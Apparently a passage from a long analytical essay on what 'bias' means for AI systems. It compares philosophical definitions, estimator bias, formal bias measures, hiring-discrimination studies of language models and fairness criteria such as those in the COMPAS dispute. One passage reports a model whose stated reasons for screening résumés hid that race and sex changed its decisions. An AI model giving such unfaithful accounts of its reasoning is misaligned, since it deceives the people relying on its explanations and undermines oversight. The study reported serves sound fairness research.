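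This doesn't make bias a matter of opinion, because people can be wrong about which norms are genuine. But an accusation of bias reflects the accuser's norms as well as the accused's behaviour. If a company's staff share the same norms and train a chatbot to follow them, they will tend to find its answers unbiased.

### Systematic mistakes that don't seem biased

Some people depart from a norm systematically without seeming biased at all. Johnson's example is someone who always pronounces the name of the logician Gödel as "girdle". Kelly himself considers people who make systematic mistakes in long division. Imagine a pupil who always leaves out a zero in the middle of an answer, so that 612 ÷ 6 comes to 12 instead of 102, and 824 ÷ 8 comes to 13 instead of 103. There is a clear standard of correctness, and she misses it in the same way every time, but hardly anyone would call her biased.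 (A statistician might, because her mistakes always make the answer too small.)

A harder case is a basketball referee who misunderstands the rule that separates charging from blocking. An attacker who runs into a defender already in position commits a charging foul. A defender who slides sideways into the attacker's path commits a blocking foul. Suppose the referee calls charging in both situations, equally often for each team. He departs from the rules systematically, so he is biased by Kelly's definition, but most people would say that he is just bad at his job.

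Kelly's view has some merit here. The referee favours defenders over attackers, though he favours neither team, and his mistake will do more harm to a team that relies on running at the basket. That team's coach could reasonably complain of a bias towards defence.

Kelly's general reply is that he is offering an explication, not a definition that fits every use of the word "bias". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that better suits some purpose, much as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. An explication can depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases, so Kelly can accept both that the "girdle" speaker is biased in his sense and that saying so sounds odd.

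This reply works for a few odd cases, but mistakes in arithmetic, logic and reading rules are a large share of the mistakes people and machines make. Under Kelly's explication, a translation program that always gets one irregular verb wrong is biased, but a company asking whether the program is biased would probably not mean that kind of error.

Kelly's idea of symmetry is more helpful. He observes that typical cases of bias break a symmetry standard, which requires treating cases alike if they are alike in the relevant respects. MatGPT clearly breaks one, since changing Mary's recorded sex but not her grades would raise her similarity score from 11 to 19. The "girdle" speaker, by contrast, gets the name wrong no matter who is listening. The referee treats the two teams alike but not attackers and defenders, which is why he seems unbiased in one comparison and biased in the other. The Friday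 burglar seems biased only once he chooses his victims by where they were born.

But breaking a symmetry isn't always wrong. Kelly discusses Buridan's ass, a donkey in a philosophical puzzle that stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. If it insisted on treating like cases alike, it would starve. A donkey that always chose the left bale would be biased, and better off because of it.

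### Error, inequality and process

Waters and Honenberger define bias as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", whether the violation is good or bad. They divide biases in AI into three main classes.

| Class | What fails to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error bias | A model and whatever it represents | A model of shoppers' habits misdescribes women because its data on them are unrepresentative |
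| Inequality bias | The treatment of different people, groups or pieces of data | The same model is less accurate for women than for men |
| Process bias | The way a system reaches a result and an ideal way of reaching it | A hotel concierge reasons that doctors have medical licences, so every guest with a licence is a practising doctor |

As the shopping model shows, one system can have more than one class of bias. The concierge also ends up with an error bias, because most of the guests are researchers attending a pharmaceutical conference. In another of Waters and Honenberger's examples, a charity's rule is to rank requests for food by need and then by distance, but its staff put every request from certain places at the bottom. The charity has a process bias because it breaks its own rule, and an inequality bias because it treats applicants differently for no good reason.

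A case can also belong to one class without belonging to another. A hospital that gives more care to patients at higher risk treats people unequally, but Waters and Honenberger point out that this may be what everyone wants. Separating the classes also helps in choosing a fix, since the shopping model needs better data, while the charity needs its staff to follow the existing rule.

The definition itself is less successful because it seems too broad, the same fault that Waters and Honenberger found in Danks and London's definition. If a mismatch between a model and reality is a broken symmetry, then so is a mismatch between a burglar's conduct and the law, or between a mispronunciation of "girdle" and the correct pronunciation. A defender of the definition could reply that those symmetries are not "contextually relevant". But then all the difficult cases would depend on what counts as contextually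 relevant, and the idea of symmetry would do little to settle them.

A stricter notion of symmetry, limited to treating like cases alike, would not count the burglar as biased. It is less clear that it would count a bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too heavy, since the scale treats everybody the same. One could say that the cases to compare are the scale's errors, and that an unbiased scale would err upwards as much as downwards. That seems right, but to apply the definition this way, one must already know which comparison to make.

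### Whether "bias" has a neutral sense

Selim Berker criticizes a different part of Kelly's account. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), from a *Philosophical Studies* symposium on Kelly's book, Berker argues that we should be suspicious of the idea that "bias" has any non-pejorative sense.

Kelly relies on that sense in his defence against counterexamples and in his reply to sceptics, who argue that nobody can know that the world isn't an elaborate illusion, since a good enough illusion would look the same. Kelly concedes that people are biased against this possibility, but says that they can still know it is false. This concession would damage his reply if "biased" were always a criticism. Berker argues that the distinction between the two senses supports neither his defence nor his reply.

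In his reply in the same symposium, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly explains what he thinks a non-pejorative bias is. He resists Berker's suggestion that anyone who uses "bias" non-evaluatively is misusing the word, and he argues that a person can know something through a bias.

Ordinary usage supports Kelly. Statisticians, engineers and gamblers all use "bias" without meaning it as a criticism, and so does an ISO/IEC technical report with the word in its title. But usage doesn't prove that the neutral and critical senses belong to a single concept. Physicists say that someone holding a heavy suitcase still does no work on it, and nobody looks for a theory that covers both this sense of "work" and the everyday one. If "bias" is like "work", Berker could allow statisticians their technical term and still deny that a bent coin and a crooked referee have anything important in common. Kelly's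 appeal to symmetry is the best answer to this, because both the coin and the referee favour one of two sides, where a fair coin or a fair referee would favour neither.

### Bias as the answer to underdetermination

The functional account starts with the neutral sense of "bias". Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, notes that stage magicians often use biased coins, to their audiences' delight. Betting with such a coin against people who think it is fair would be wrong because it breaches their trust, not because the coin is biased.

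Antony then asks how people can learn anything when data never single out one hypothesis, just as the numbers 2, 4, 6 don't single out one rule. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine called this problem underdetermination. Yet children master the grammar of their language by about age four, just by hearing other people talk. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children must be born with assumptions that rule out most possible grammars. Antony counts such assumptions as biases, along with scientists' preference for simple theories, because they narrow the possibilities when the evidence alone cannot.

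Johnson's main example is vision. A printed disc that is pale at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and if you turn the page upside down it looks like a dent. The same light could reach the eye from a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below, or a flat disc with shaded ink. The visual system settles on the bump because it relies on the assumption that light comes from above, as it usually does on the surface of the Earth. On the printed page this gives the wrong answer, since the disc is flat. Johnson suggests that deep-sea creatures accustomed to light from cracks in the seabed would see the bump as a dent. People do not notice that they make this assumption, and vision scientists had to discover it by experiment.

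On the functional account, social biases serve the same purpose, as when Mary's three evaluators draw a conclusion about her ability from her sex.

Tom Mitchell made the same point about machine learning in his 1980 argument about inductive bias. In a passage that Waters and Honenberger quote, he defines bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms are poisonous from three yes-or-no features: a red cap, spots and a ring on the stem. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of mushroom, and the program has seen six of them, with correct labels. Each of the two remaining kinds could be safe or poisonous, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the data. For either unseen kind, two of those rules classify it as safe and two as poisonous. The data alone would leave the same tie for any unseen kind, however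 many others the program had seen. Knowledge of how poisonous mushrooms tend to look could provide a basis for choosing.

Waters and Honenberger warn that this argument shows only that a learner needs some inductive bias, and doesn't defend any particular one. One of the four rules gets both unseen mushrooms wrong, and a program that selected that rule would be worse than one that gave no answer. They also note that someone who chooses a rule because of what botanists know about mushrooms is hardly biased by the usual standards of good reasoning.

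The functional account therefore needs a way to separate good biases from bad ones. Antony proposes that bad biases are good ones operating in the wrong circumstances. For example, psychologists have found that children expect the members of a category to share a hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. This expectation works well enough for tigers but very badly for ethnic groups. Likewise, MatGPT's method of comparing applicants with past successes would be reasonable if men and women had always had the same chances.

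But we can call the circumstances wrong only if we already have a standard for what the bias should produce. Johnson accepts that a neutral account of bias needs an additional theory to identify bad biases. Antony also sees this difficulty, and coined "bias paradox" for the problem of criticising partiality after giving up impartiality as an ideal.

In his reply to Johnson, Kelly objects that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as underdetermination. A referee who clearly sees a foul and ignores it because the home team committed it would be such a case, since nothing about the foul was in doubt. A defender of the functional account could reply that evidence never excludes every alternative, since the referee's eyes might have deceived him. But that is equally true of an honest referee who calls the foul, so it can't explain why only one of them is biased. The program that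 follows a landlord's instruction to turn away an ethnic group raises the same problem, because it is clearly biased even though it isn't guessing at anything.

### When a biased estimate is more accurate

Statisticians can show exactly when a bias helps. They often judge an estimator by its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its estimates and the true value. Each error has two parts: the distance from the estimate to the estimator's own average, and the distance from that average to the true value. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives

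mean squared error = variance + bias²

where the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. (The product of the two parts drops out, because the estimates' distances from their own average add up to zero.) An unbiased estimator with a variance of 9 has a mean squared error of 9 + 0² = 9. An estimator with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has a mean squared error of 4 + 1² = 5, so it is more accurate overall despite its bias.

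Those numbers could arise when a teacher estimates each pupil's true level, meaning the average mark the pupil would get over many similar exams. A single exam mark is an unbiased estimate, but luck gives it a variance of 9. So the teacher adds two thirds of the pupil's mark to one third of the class average, which is 60. This reduces the variance from 9 to 4, because multiplying a mark by two thirds multiplies its variance by four ninths. However, it also moves every estimate towards 60.

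| Pupil's true level | Average blended estimate | Bias | Error of the blend (mean squared) | Error of the exam alone (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 63 | 62 | −1 | 5 | 9 |
| 66 | 64 | −2 | 8 | 9 |
| 69 | 66 | −3 | 13 | 9 |

The blend is more accurate for pupils near the average and less accurate for the strongest pupil, whose estimate is on average three marks too low. In a class where most pupils are close to 60, the teacher's estimates will be more accurate overall. The 2020 A-level adjustment disadvantaged strong students at weak schools for a broadly similar reason.

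Danks and London observe that developers often introduce such biases deliberately, to stop a model from mistaking chance features of a small dataset for real patterns. Waters and Honenberger add that this kind of bias is good only as a way to lower variance. If the teacher could set four exams and average the marks, the variance would fall to 9/4 = 2.25 with no bias, and the result would be more accurate than the blend for every pupil in the table.

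On the functional account, the class average is a bias because it helps to answer a question that one exam leaves open. On Kelly's account, whether the blended mark is biased depends on the norm. If teachers ought to make their estimates as accurate as possible overall, the blended mark follows the norm better than the raw mark does. But if they ought to judge each pupil only by that pupil's own work, the blended mark systematically departs from the norm, and the pupil whose true level is 69 has a legitimate complaint.

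### What each account explains

Both accounts require a bias to be systematic, and neither requires a biased system to hold a prejudiced belief. Johnson argues that they also overlap on Kelly's idea of symmetry. The donkey has no reason to prefer either bale of hay, so if it always goes left, it is both breaking a symmetry and settling a question that the evidence left open. She is right about the donkey, but the referee who ignores a clear foul breaks a symmetry where no question was open, so the overlap is only partial.

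Johnson compares the disagreement to an older one in psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and emphasised the systematic errors they cause. Gerd Gigerenzer replied that such shortcuts are often efficient ways to decide with limited information. The same shortcut can be efficient and still cause systematic errors, just as the blended mark is a good estimate for one pupil and a bad one for another.

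The functional account is more helpful for finding out how a bias works and how to change it. Johnson gives the example of a person who assumes that men are dangerous. The assumption might be in the person's beliefs, where argument could change it, or in their perception, where Johnson thinks repeated exposure to counterexamples would work better. Correcting the person's beliefs could leave the assumption in their perception, and vice versa.

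Kelly's account better explains what people are accusing each other of and why they disagree. Johnson imagines a fourth evaluator, Dr. R, who never learns Mary's sex and rejects her because of her low score on a standardised test. Johnson argues that if women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Dr. R's method may be biased against them, since that unequal access explains why it excludes them. Someone who thinks evaluators need only apply the same test to everyone will deny this. The two sides can agree about how the method works and still disagree about whether a genuine norm forbids it.

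Explaining the nurse pictures requires both accounts. A request for a picture of a nurse doesn't specify a man or a woman, but a realistic picture usually has to show one or the other, so the image generator relies on an assumption it learned in training. A developer who made it show equal numbers of each would only be replacing that assumption with another. Whether the developer should do so depends on what norm pictures of nurses ought to follow, and the request doesn't specify that either.

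## Is bias the same as unexpectedly skewed output?

Someone who wanted to avoid arguing about norms could define bias as unexpectedly skewed output. Nobody would then have to decide how pictures of nurses ought to look. People do notice many biases because the output surprises them. The Twitter user who gave PULSE a pixelated photo of Barack Obama presumably didn't expect to get back a white man's face.

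"Unexpected" can mean at least three things. An observer might not have predicted the output, the designer might not have intended it, or the users might have been entitled to something else. Each meaning implies a different standard for judging the output. These standards give different results if, for example, a cheat loads a die so that it lands on six half the time, and the other players watch him throw it 1,000 times.

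| What "unexpected" means | Reference standard | Is the die biased after 1,000 throws? |
|---|---|---|
| An observer would not have predicted it | The observer's forecast | No |
| The designer did not intend it | The designer's plan | No |
| The users were entitled to something else | What users have a right to | Yes |

### What an observer would have predicted

Suppose a player expects a die to be fair at first, then updates the forecast by a standard rule: divide the number of sixes so far plus one by the number of throws plus six. Before the first throw, this gives 1/6, or 16.7%. After 500 sixes in 1,000 throws, it gives 501/1,006, or 49.8%. The die still lands on six 33 percentage points more often than a fair die would, but it now matches the player's forecast almost exactly. If bias meant departing from an observer's forecast, the die would no longer be biased for this player, but it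 would be biased for a newcomer who expected it to be fair.

Output can be unexpectedly skewed without being biased. Suppose commentators expect a party to average 45% of the vote across 50 districts, but a forecasting program predicts an average of 40%. The program's forecasts are systematically lower than expected. If the party then averages 40%, the forecasts had no statistical bias, and they looked skewed because the commentators' expectations were five points too high.

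### What the designer intended

People can build biased things on purpose. A cheat's loaded die rolls the way he wanted, and a rental program that rejects applicants from an ethnic group on the landlord's instructions works as the landlord intended. Engineers often call any departure from a system's specification a bug, but these biases are part of what was specified.

People can also build unbiased systems by accident. For example, the owner of a shopping site might tell the engineers to list the site's own brand first, but a programming error disables that rule, so customers see products in order of price. The output differs from the plan every time, yet it treats the brands more evenly than the plan would have.

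People often set up a system without intending any particular distribution of outcomes. The Toronto school boards that assigned online classes alphabetically presumably had no view on how many Chinese-Canadian children should start late. Any number would have been unintended, including the same proportion as for everyone else, so we can't measure the skew against the boards' intentions.

### What users are entitled to expect

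A teacher can expect that a pupil will be late (a prediction) and still expect the pupil to be on time (a demand). In the second sense, "unexpectedly skewed" correctly describes the loaded die, because players are entitled to a fair die even when they know this one is loaded. It correctly excludes the election forecast, because its users were entitled to accuracy and got it.

The definition succeeds here only because it reintroduces a norm. "Output that is skewed away from what users are entitled to" is close to Kelly's account of bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, and the word "unexpected" no longer adds anything. Anyone using the definition still has to say what users are entitled to, which is the argument it was supposed to avoid.

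Defining bias as unexpectedly skewed output also puts the focus on the wrong people in some cases. The user of a hiring program is the employer, who may get exactly what the contract promised while the program treats applicants unfairly. The definition leaves out disclosed biases too. If a political party runs a chatbot and announces on its front page that the chatbot argues the party's case, users have no right to neutral answers. Most people would still call the answers biased, though not necessarily as a complaint.

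### When surprise is evidence

Surprise is better understood as evidence of bias than as part of its definition. Suppose a bag holds 99 fair dice and one loaded to land on six half the time. Someone draws a die at random and throws three sixes in a row. Each six is three times as likely from the loaded die (1/2 against 1/6), so the odds that the die is loaded rise from 1:99 to 27:99, a probability of about 21%. The surprising run is a good reason to examine the die, but the die is still more likely to be fair. After six sixes in a row, the probability that it is loaded is about 88%.

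This calculation works because the player knows how a fair die behaves. When the expectation is doubtful, a surprise may show only that the expectation was wrong, as it did for the commentators. A lack of surprise is even weaker evidence. People who have mostly seen female nurses in films may find nothing odd in 95 women out of 100, because their expectations and the image generator's output could come from the same sort of pictures.

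### Two formal definitions

A formal definition has to state its reference standard, so it should be harder to smuggle one in. Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-level Bias Elimination through a Decoding Approach with Knowledge Augmentation*, the paper on the AMBEDKAR system, define bias as a systematic deviation from a distribution of appropriate responses. They call a model biased if there is some group of inputs S for which

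D_f(y | x ∈ S) ≠ D_Y\*(y | x ∈ S)

Here f is the model, which turns an input x into an output y. Its full name is f_θ, where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. X is the set of all inputs, Y is the set of all outputs, and S is part of X, such as all the applications from girls. The left side, D_f, is how often the model gives each output for inputs in S. Y\* is the set of appropriate outputs, and D_Y\* is how often each output ought to appear. The deviation must also be repeatable, which rules out chance. (The definition mentions P(X), the frequency of each input, but the condition itself does not use it.)

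Resnik offers a definition that needs no list of appropriate answers. He measures how little a system's output depends on its input:

B = 1 / D(P_f(o | a; X) ‖ P_f(o; X))

B is the amount of bias, f is the system, a is the input and o is the output. X now stands for the system's internal structure and parameters, not for inputs. P_f(o; X) is the probability of each output before the system has seen the input, and P_f(o | a; X) is the probability afterwards. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

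D(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all outputs, of P(o) × log₂(P(o)/Q(o))

D is zero if the two distributions are identical. The bias is 1/D, so it is large when the input barely matters and infinite when the input doesn't matter at all. Resnik has in mind a system that follows its prior inclination regardless of the evidence.

Suppose a school has places for half its applicants and has promised to draw lots. Half the applicants are boys, and the program that draws the lots receives only each applicant's sex. The appropriate distribution gives every applicant a 50% chance of a place. All three versions of the program below also give a 50% chance to an applicant whose sex is unknown.

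| Program | Boys admitted | Girls admitted | Departs from the appropriate distribution? | D | Resnik's B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair lottery | 50% | 50% | No | 0 | Infinite |
| Tilted lottery | 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Boys only | 100% | 0% | Yes | 1 | 1 |

For the tilted lottery, D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53, and B = 1/0.53 = 1.9. The definitions rank the programs in opposite orders. By Resnik's measure, the fair lottery is infinitely biased because its output doesn't depend on its input, and the program that admits only boys is the least biased of the three because its output depends on its input the most.

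Resnik means this first measure to be neutral between good and bad bias, and it picks out a real fault. A teacher who gives every essay the same mark has this fault, and so would an image generator that drew a woman even when asked for a male nurse. But the measure can't detect discrimination, which usually means paying attention to something one should ignore.

He therefore suggests a second measure for harmful bias, which in simplified notation is

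B_h = 1 / D(P_used ‖ P_allowed)

B_h is harmful bias. P_used is the probability of each output given the system's full representation of the input, and P_allowed is the probability after removing any information that it would be wrong to use, such as a person's race or sex. This is the right comparison, but the formula seems to be upside down. If removing an applicant's sex changes nothing, D is zero and the harmful bias is infinite. Resnik's published version has the same inverse. Without the inverse, the three school programs would score 0, 0.53 and 1, rising with their departure from the promised lottery. The corrected measure still relies on a norm, as the AMBEDKAR definition does, because someone has to say which information is wrong to use.

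The AMBEDKAR definition has a different weakness. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't measure what they define. They took sentences from Indian news stories, blanked out the names of religions and castes, and asked models to fill in the blanks. The bias score is the percentage of blanks where the model restored the original word. In one example, a community in Uttar Pradesh protests against the rollback of job quotas. A model that writes "Dalit", the name for people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, is correct and scores 100%, while one that wrongly guesses "Muslim" scores zero.

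The score is based on the idea that a model that repeatedly infers an identity from its context has learned to associate the two. Such associations can be worrying, as when a model links Muslims with terrorism. But the score counts correct guesses as bias and fails to detect false stereotypes. Larger models such as GPT-4o scored worse, perhaps only because they know more about Indian news.

### Are language models bound to be biased?

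Resnik's main argument doesn't depend on his formulas. Developers train a language model to assign high probability to text that people have written, so a good model by definition matches the patterns in that text. To match them well, it has to capture much of what shaped the text, including grammar and everyday physics but also stereotypes. Nothing in this training marks which patterns are acceptable to use.

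Resnik illustrates this with three statements that he takes to be true in the United States: a nurse is a healthcare worker, a nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Being a healthcare worker is part of what "nurse" means. Wearing blue is just a fact about hospitals today, but nobody minds if people use it to guess who is a nurse. At a party, though, it would be offensive to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported the guess. Resnik argues that a system that learns only from which words occur together has no basis for telling these cases apart.

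Developers train models further, usually by having people rate answers and adjusting the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Resnik argues that the raters and the people who instruct them have biases of their own. Developers also limit how far this training can move the model, because a model that moves too far can start producing gibberish that still earns high ratings. Resnik compares the process to squeezing a balloon, where pushing in one part makes another bulge. He concludes that developers can't solve the problem without rethinking the design.

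If Resnik is right, an informed observer should predict harmful biases in language models. He says that a model which captures the biases in its training text is doing what it was "meant to do". If bias meant a skew that observers didn't predict or designers didn't intend, these models wouldn't count as biased.

This argument is weakest where it infers what a model learns from how it is trained. Training that doesn't distinguish acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones can still produce a model that distinguishes them, because people write about the difference. The training text surely includes complaints from women doctors whom strangers took for nurses. Resnik grants that models can describe the difference and that he has no proof they fail to encode it. But he thinks good answers to direct questions are poor evidence that they encode it, since a model can give such answers and still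 be biased elsewhere.

Hiring tests provide some evidence about how models behave when nobody asks them about bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports an invariance test, which changes one feature that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. The test gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for entry-level jobs, identical except for names common among Black or White Americans, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. Economists had found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment with large US employers. Resnik's account of learning from human text would predict such a gap in the model's answers.

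The 13 newer models did not follow this pattern. Nine favoured Black applicants, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in the later training, but they did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, the reversal fits Resnik's claim that this training replaces one set of biases with another.

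GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, is harder for Resnik to explain because it showed no detectable gap by race or sex. Developers can apparently remove a particular bias on a particular test without redesigning language models. He could answer that other biases remain, and nobody can test for all of them. That makes his strongest claim difficult to refute or confirm.

### Adding realistic context

A model that passes a simple test can fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real IT résumés, changed only details that signalled race and sex, such as names and pronouns, and had eight language models screen them. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three of Google's open Gemma models and Mistral Small 24B. Every prompt included one of four instructions against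 bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

The instructions seemed to work with a short, generic prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

| Prompt | Models | Gap in interview rates in favour of Black candidates |
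|---|---|---|
| Generic | Mistral and the Gemma models | About 2 points or less |
| With details about Meta | Mistral | 11 points |
| With details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| The same, with brief reasoning first | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No measurable gap |
| The same, with reasoning and the top-10% rule | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap returned |

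The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The direction was the same with details about General Motors and Palantir.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those remarks. The instructions against bias are another possible cause. One instruction, to watch for requirements that might exclude protected groups, could push the model towards those groups, although another explicitly forbids favouring disadvantaged groups. Since every prompt contained an instruction of this kind, the experiment can't show what the models would have done without one. Gao and colleagues used no such instruction and found much smaller gaps in the same direction, so the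 instructions may have enlarged the effect without creating it. Neither experiment reproduces real hiring very closely. The prompts about Meta, for example, had no detailed job description.

The models' written reasons did not reveal that race or sex affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, its stated reason for accepting a Black woman was that her experience with military networks would transfer to Meta, but one of its stated reasons for rejecting a White man with the same résumé was that his experience was in the military.

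Karvonen and Marks had more success inside the open models. They averaged a model's internal activity over prompts about Black people, did the same for White people, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then moved the activity for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction, and repeated the process for men and women. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1, while scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The result suggests that developers can isolate some of what Resnik fears is inseparable. But Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to neutralise race and sex.

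### What researchers expect to find

Researchers usually look for the biases they already have reason to expect. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, write that they expected models to favour men throughout hiring. They tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and found that women were about 14% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job. They suggest that the models may be overcompensating, or that the test may be too shallow to reach the models' deeper biases. The second explanation is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a result in favour of men, and researchers are less likely to doubt a test that confirms what they expected.

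Gerszberg and colleagues could find this result because they compared identical résumés and counted a difference in either direction as bias. A test that measured only how often models disadvantage women would have missed it. The hiring results showed a bias against men, but when the researchers asked about pay, most of the models offered women slightly less. Testing only one of these decisions would have missed the bias in the other.

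*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap using 2,484 résumés and five models. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior one, and the average salary estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations. Part of the gap came from wording, because the men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior one.

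Expectations also determine which groups researchers compare. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. Keita and colleagues note that studies of language models seldom include Arab applicants, although field experiments have found that employers discriminate against them. They also cite a review of field experiments that found discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive candidates to be at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. A model that rejected applicants over 55 at twice the usual rate could have passed every hiring test described here, because both versions of each résumé belonged to someone of the same age.

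## When is a skew between groups unfair?

A hiring model that rejects applicants over 55 at twice the usual rate is skewed against them, but that figure alone doesn't show the model is unfair. The model may be marking people down for their age, or the job may need a qualification that colleges introduced ten years ago and few older applicants hold. Treating everyone identically can also be a mistake. Waters and Honenberger give the example of a financial questionnaire that asks US citizens about their green cards, the permits that let foreigners live in the country permanently.

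Researchers have tried to find a test, based on comparing groups, that every fair system would pass. The philosopher Brian Hedden lists eleven candidates in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Most of the debate has been about selection rates, error rates and calibration.

### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

Suppose a tax office uses a program to flag returns for inspection. It has 1,000 returns from self-employed people, half of which contain a serious error, and 1,000 from employees, of which 20% do. Those shares are the groups' base rates. In both groups the program catches 75% of the faulty returns, and 75% of the returns it flags are faulty. (Suppose also that the office eventually learns the truth about every return.)

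| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 375 | 150 |
| Faulty but missed | 125 | 50 |
| Correct but flagged | 125 | 50 |
| Correct and left alone | 375 | 750 |

To state the criteria exactly, let Y be 1 for a faulty return and 0 for a correct one, let F be 1 if the program flags the return and 0 otherwise, and let G be the taxpayer's group, a or b. P(F = 1 | G = a) is then the share of group a's returns that the program flags.

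Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, means flagging the same share of each group:

P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b)

The program fails this test, because it flags 50% of the self-employed and 20% of employees.

Equal error rates means making each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of correct returns that the program flags, and the false negative rate is the share of faulty returns that it misses:

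P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

The false negative rate is 25% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 25% (125/500) for the self-employed and 6.25% (50/800) for employees.

Calibration within groups applies to programs that give a probability, or score, S. Among the people in each group with a given score, the share of positives should equal that score:

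P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s, for every score s

For a plain flag, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires flags to be right equally often in each group. The tax program passes because 75% of its flags are right in both groups. This percentage is called the positive predictive value, or PPV.

So a flag is equally good evidence against anyone, but a self-employed person with a correct return is four times as likely to be inspected as an employee with one. If an inspection takes eight hours of paperwork, people with correct returns lose an average of two hours each if they are self-employed and half an hour if they are employees.

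### Why the false positive rates differ

The gap follows from the other numbers. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are pN positives. The program catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, so it has pN(1 − FNR) true positives. Those make up a share PPV of all its flags. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N negatives gives the false positive rate:

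FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the self-employed this is 1 × 1/3 × 0.75 = 25%, and for employees it is 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.75 = 6.25%. Only the first factor differs. Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that if two groups have different base rates, a tool whose flags are equally reliable for both can't also have equal error rates.

The one way to have both predictive parity and equal error rates here is to have no false positives. The program need not be perfect. If it flagged half the faulty returns in each group and no correct ones, every group would have a PPV of 100%, a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 50%.

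### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using questions about topics such as past arrests, work and housing, but not race.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters examined records from Broward County, Florida, and counted any score above 4 as high risk. Among people with no recorded reoffence within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) as high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

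Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica had judged the scores by error rates, while its critics used predictive parity and calibration.

Both sides were broadly right about the figures. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If COMPAS had had equal PPVs and false negative rates for both groups, then by the identity, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, partly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did. Chouldechova also found a significant gap with a cutoff of 7, which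 is higher than the ProPublica cutoff that some critics thought was too low.

*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes the dispute as philosophical rather than statistical once people understand this arithmetic. That is mostly right, but whether the records measured crime or policing remained an important factual question.

### The theorem for scores

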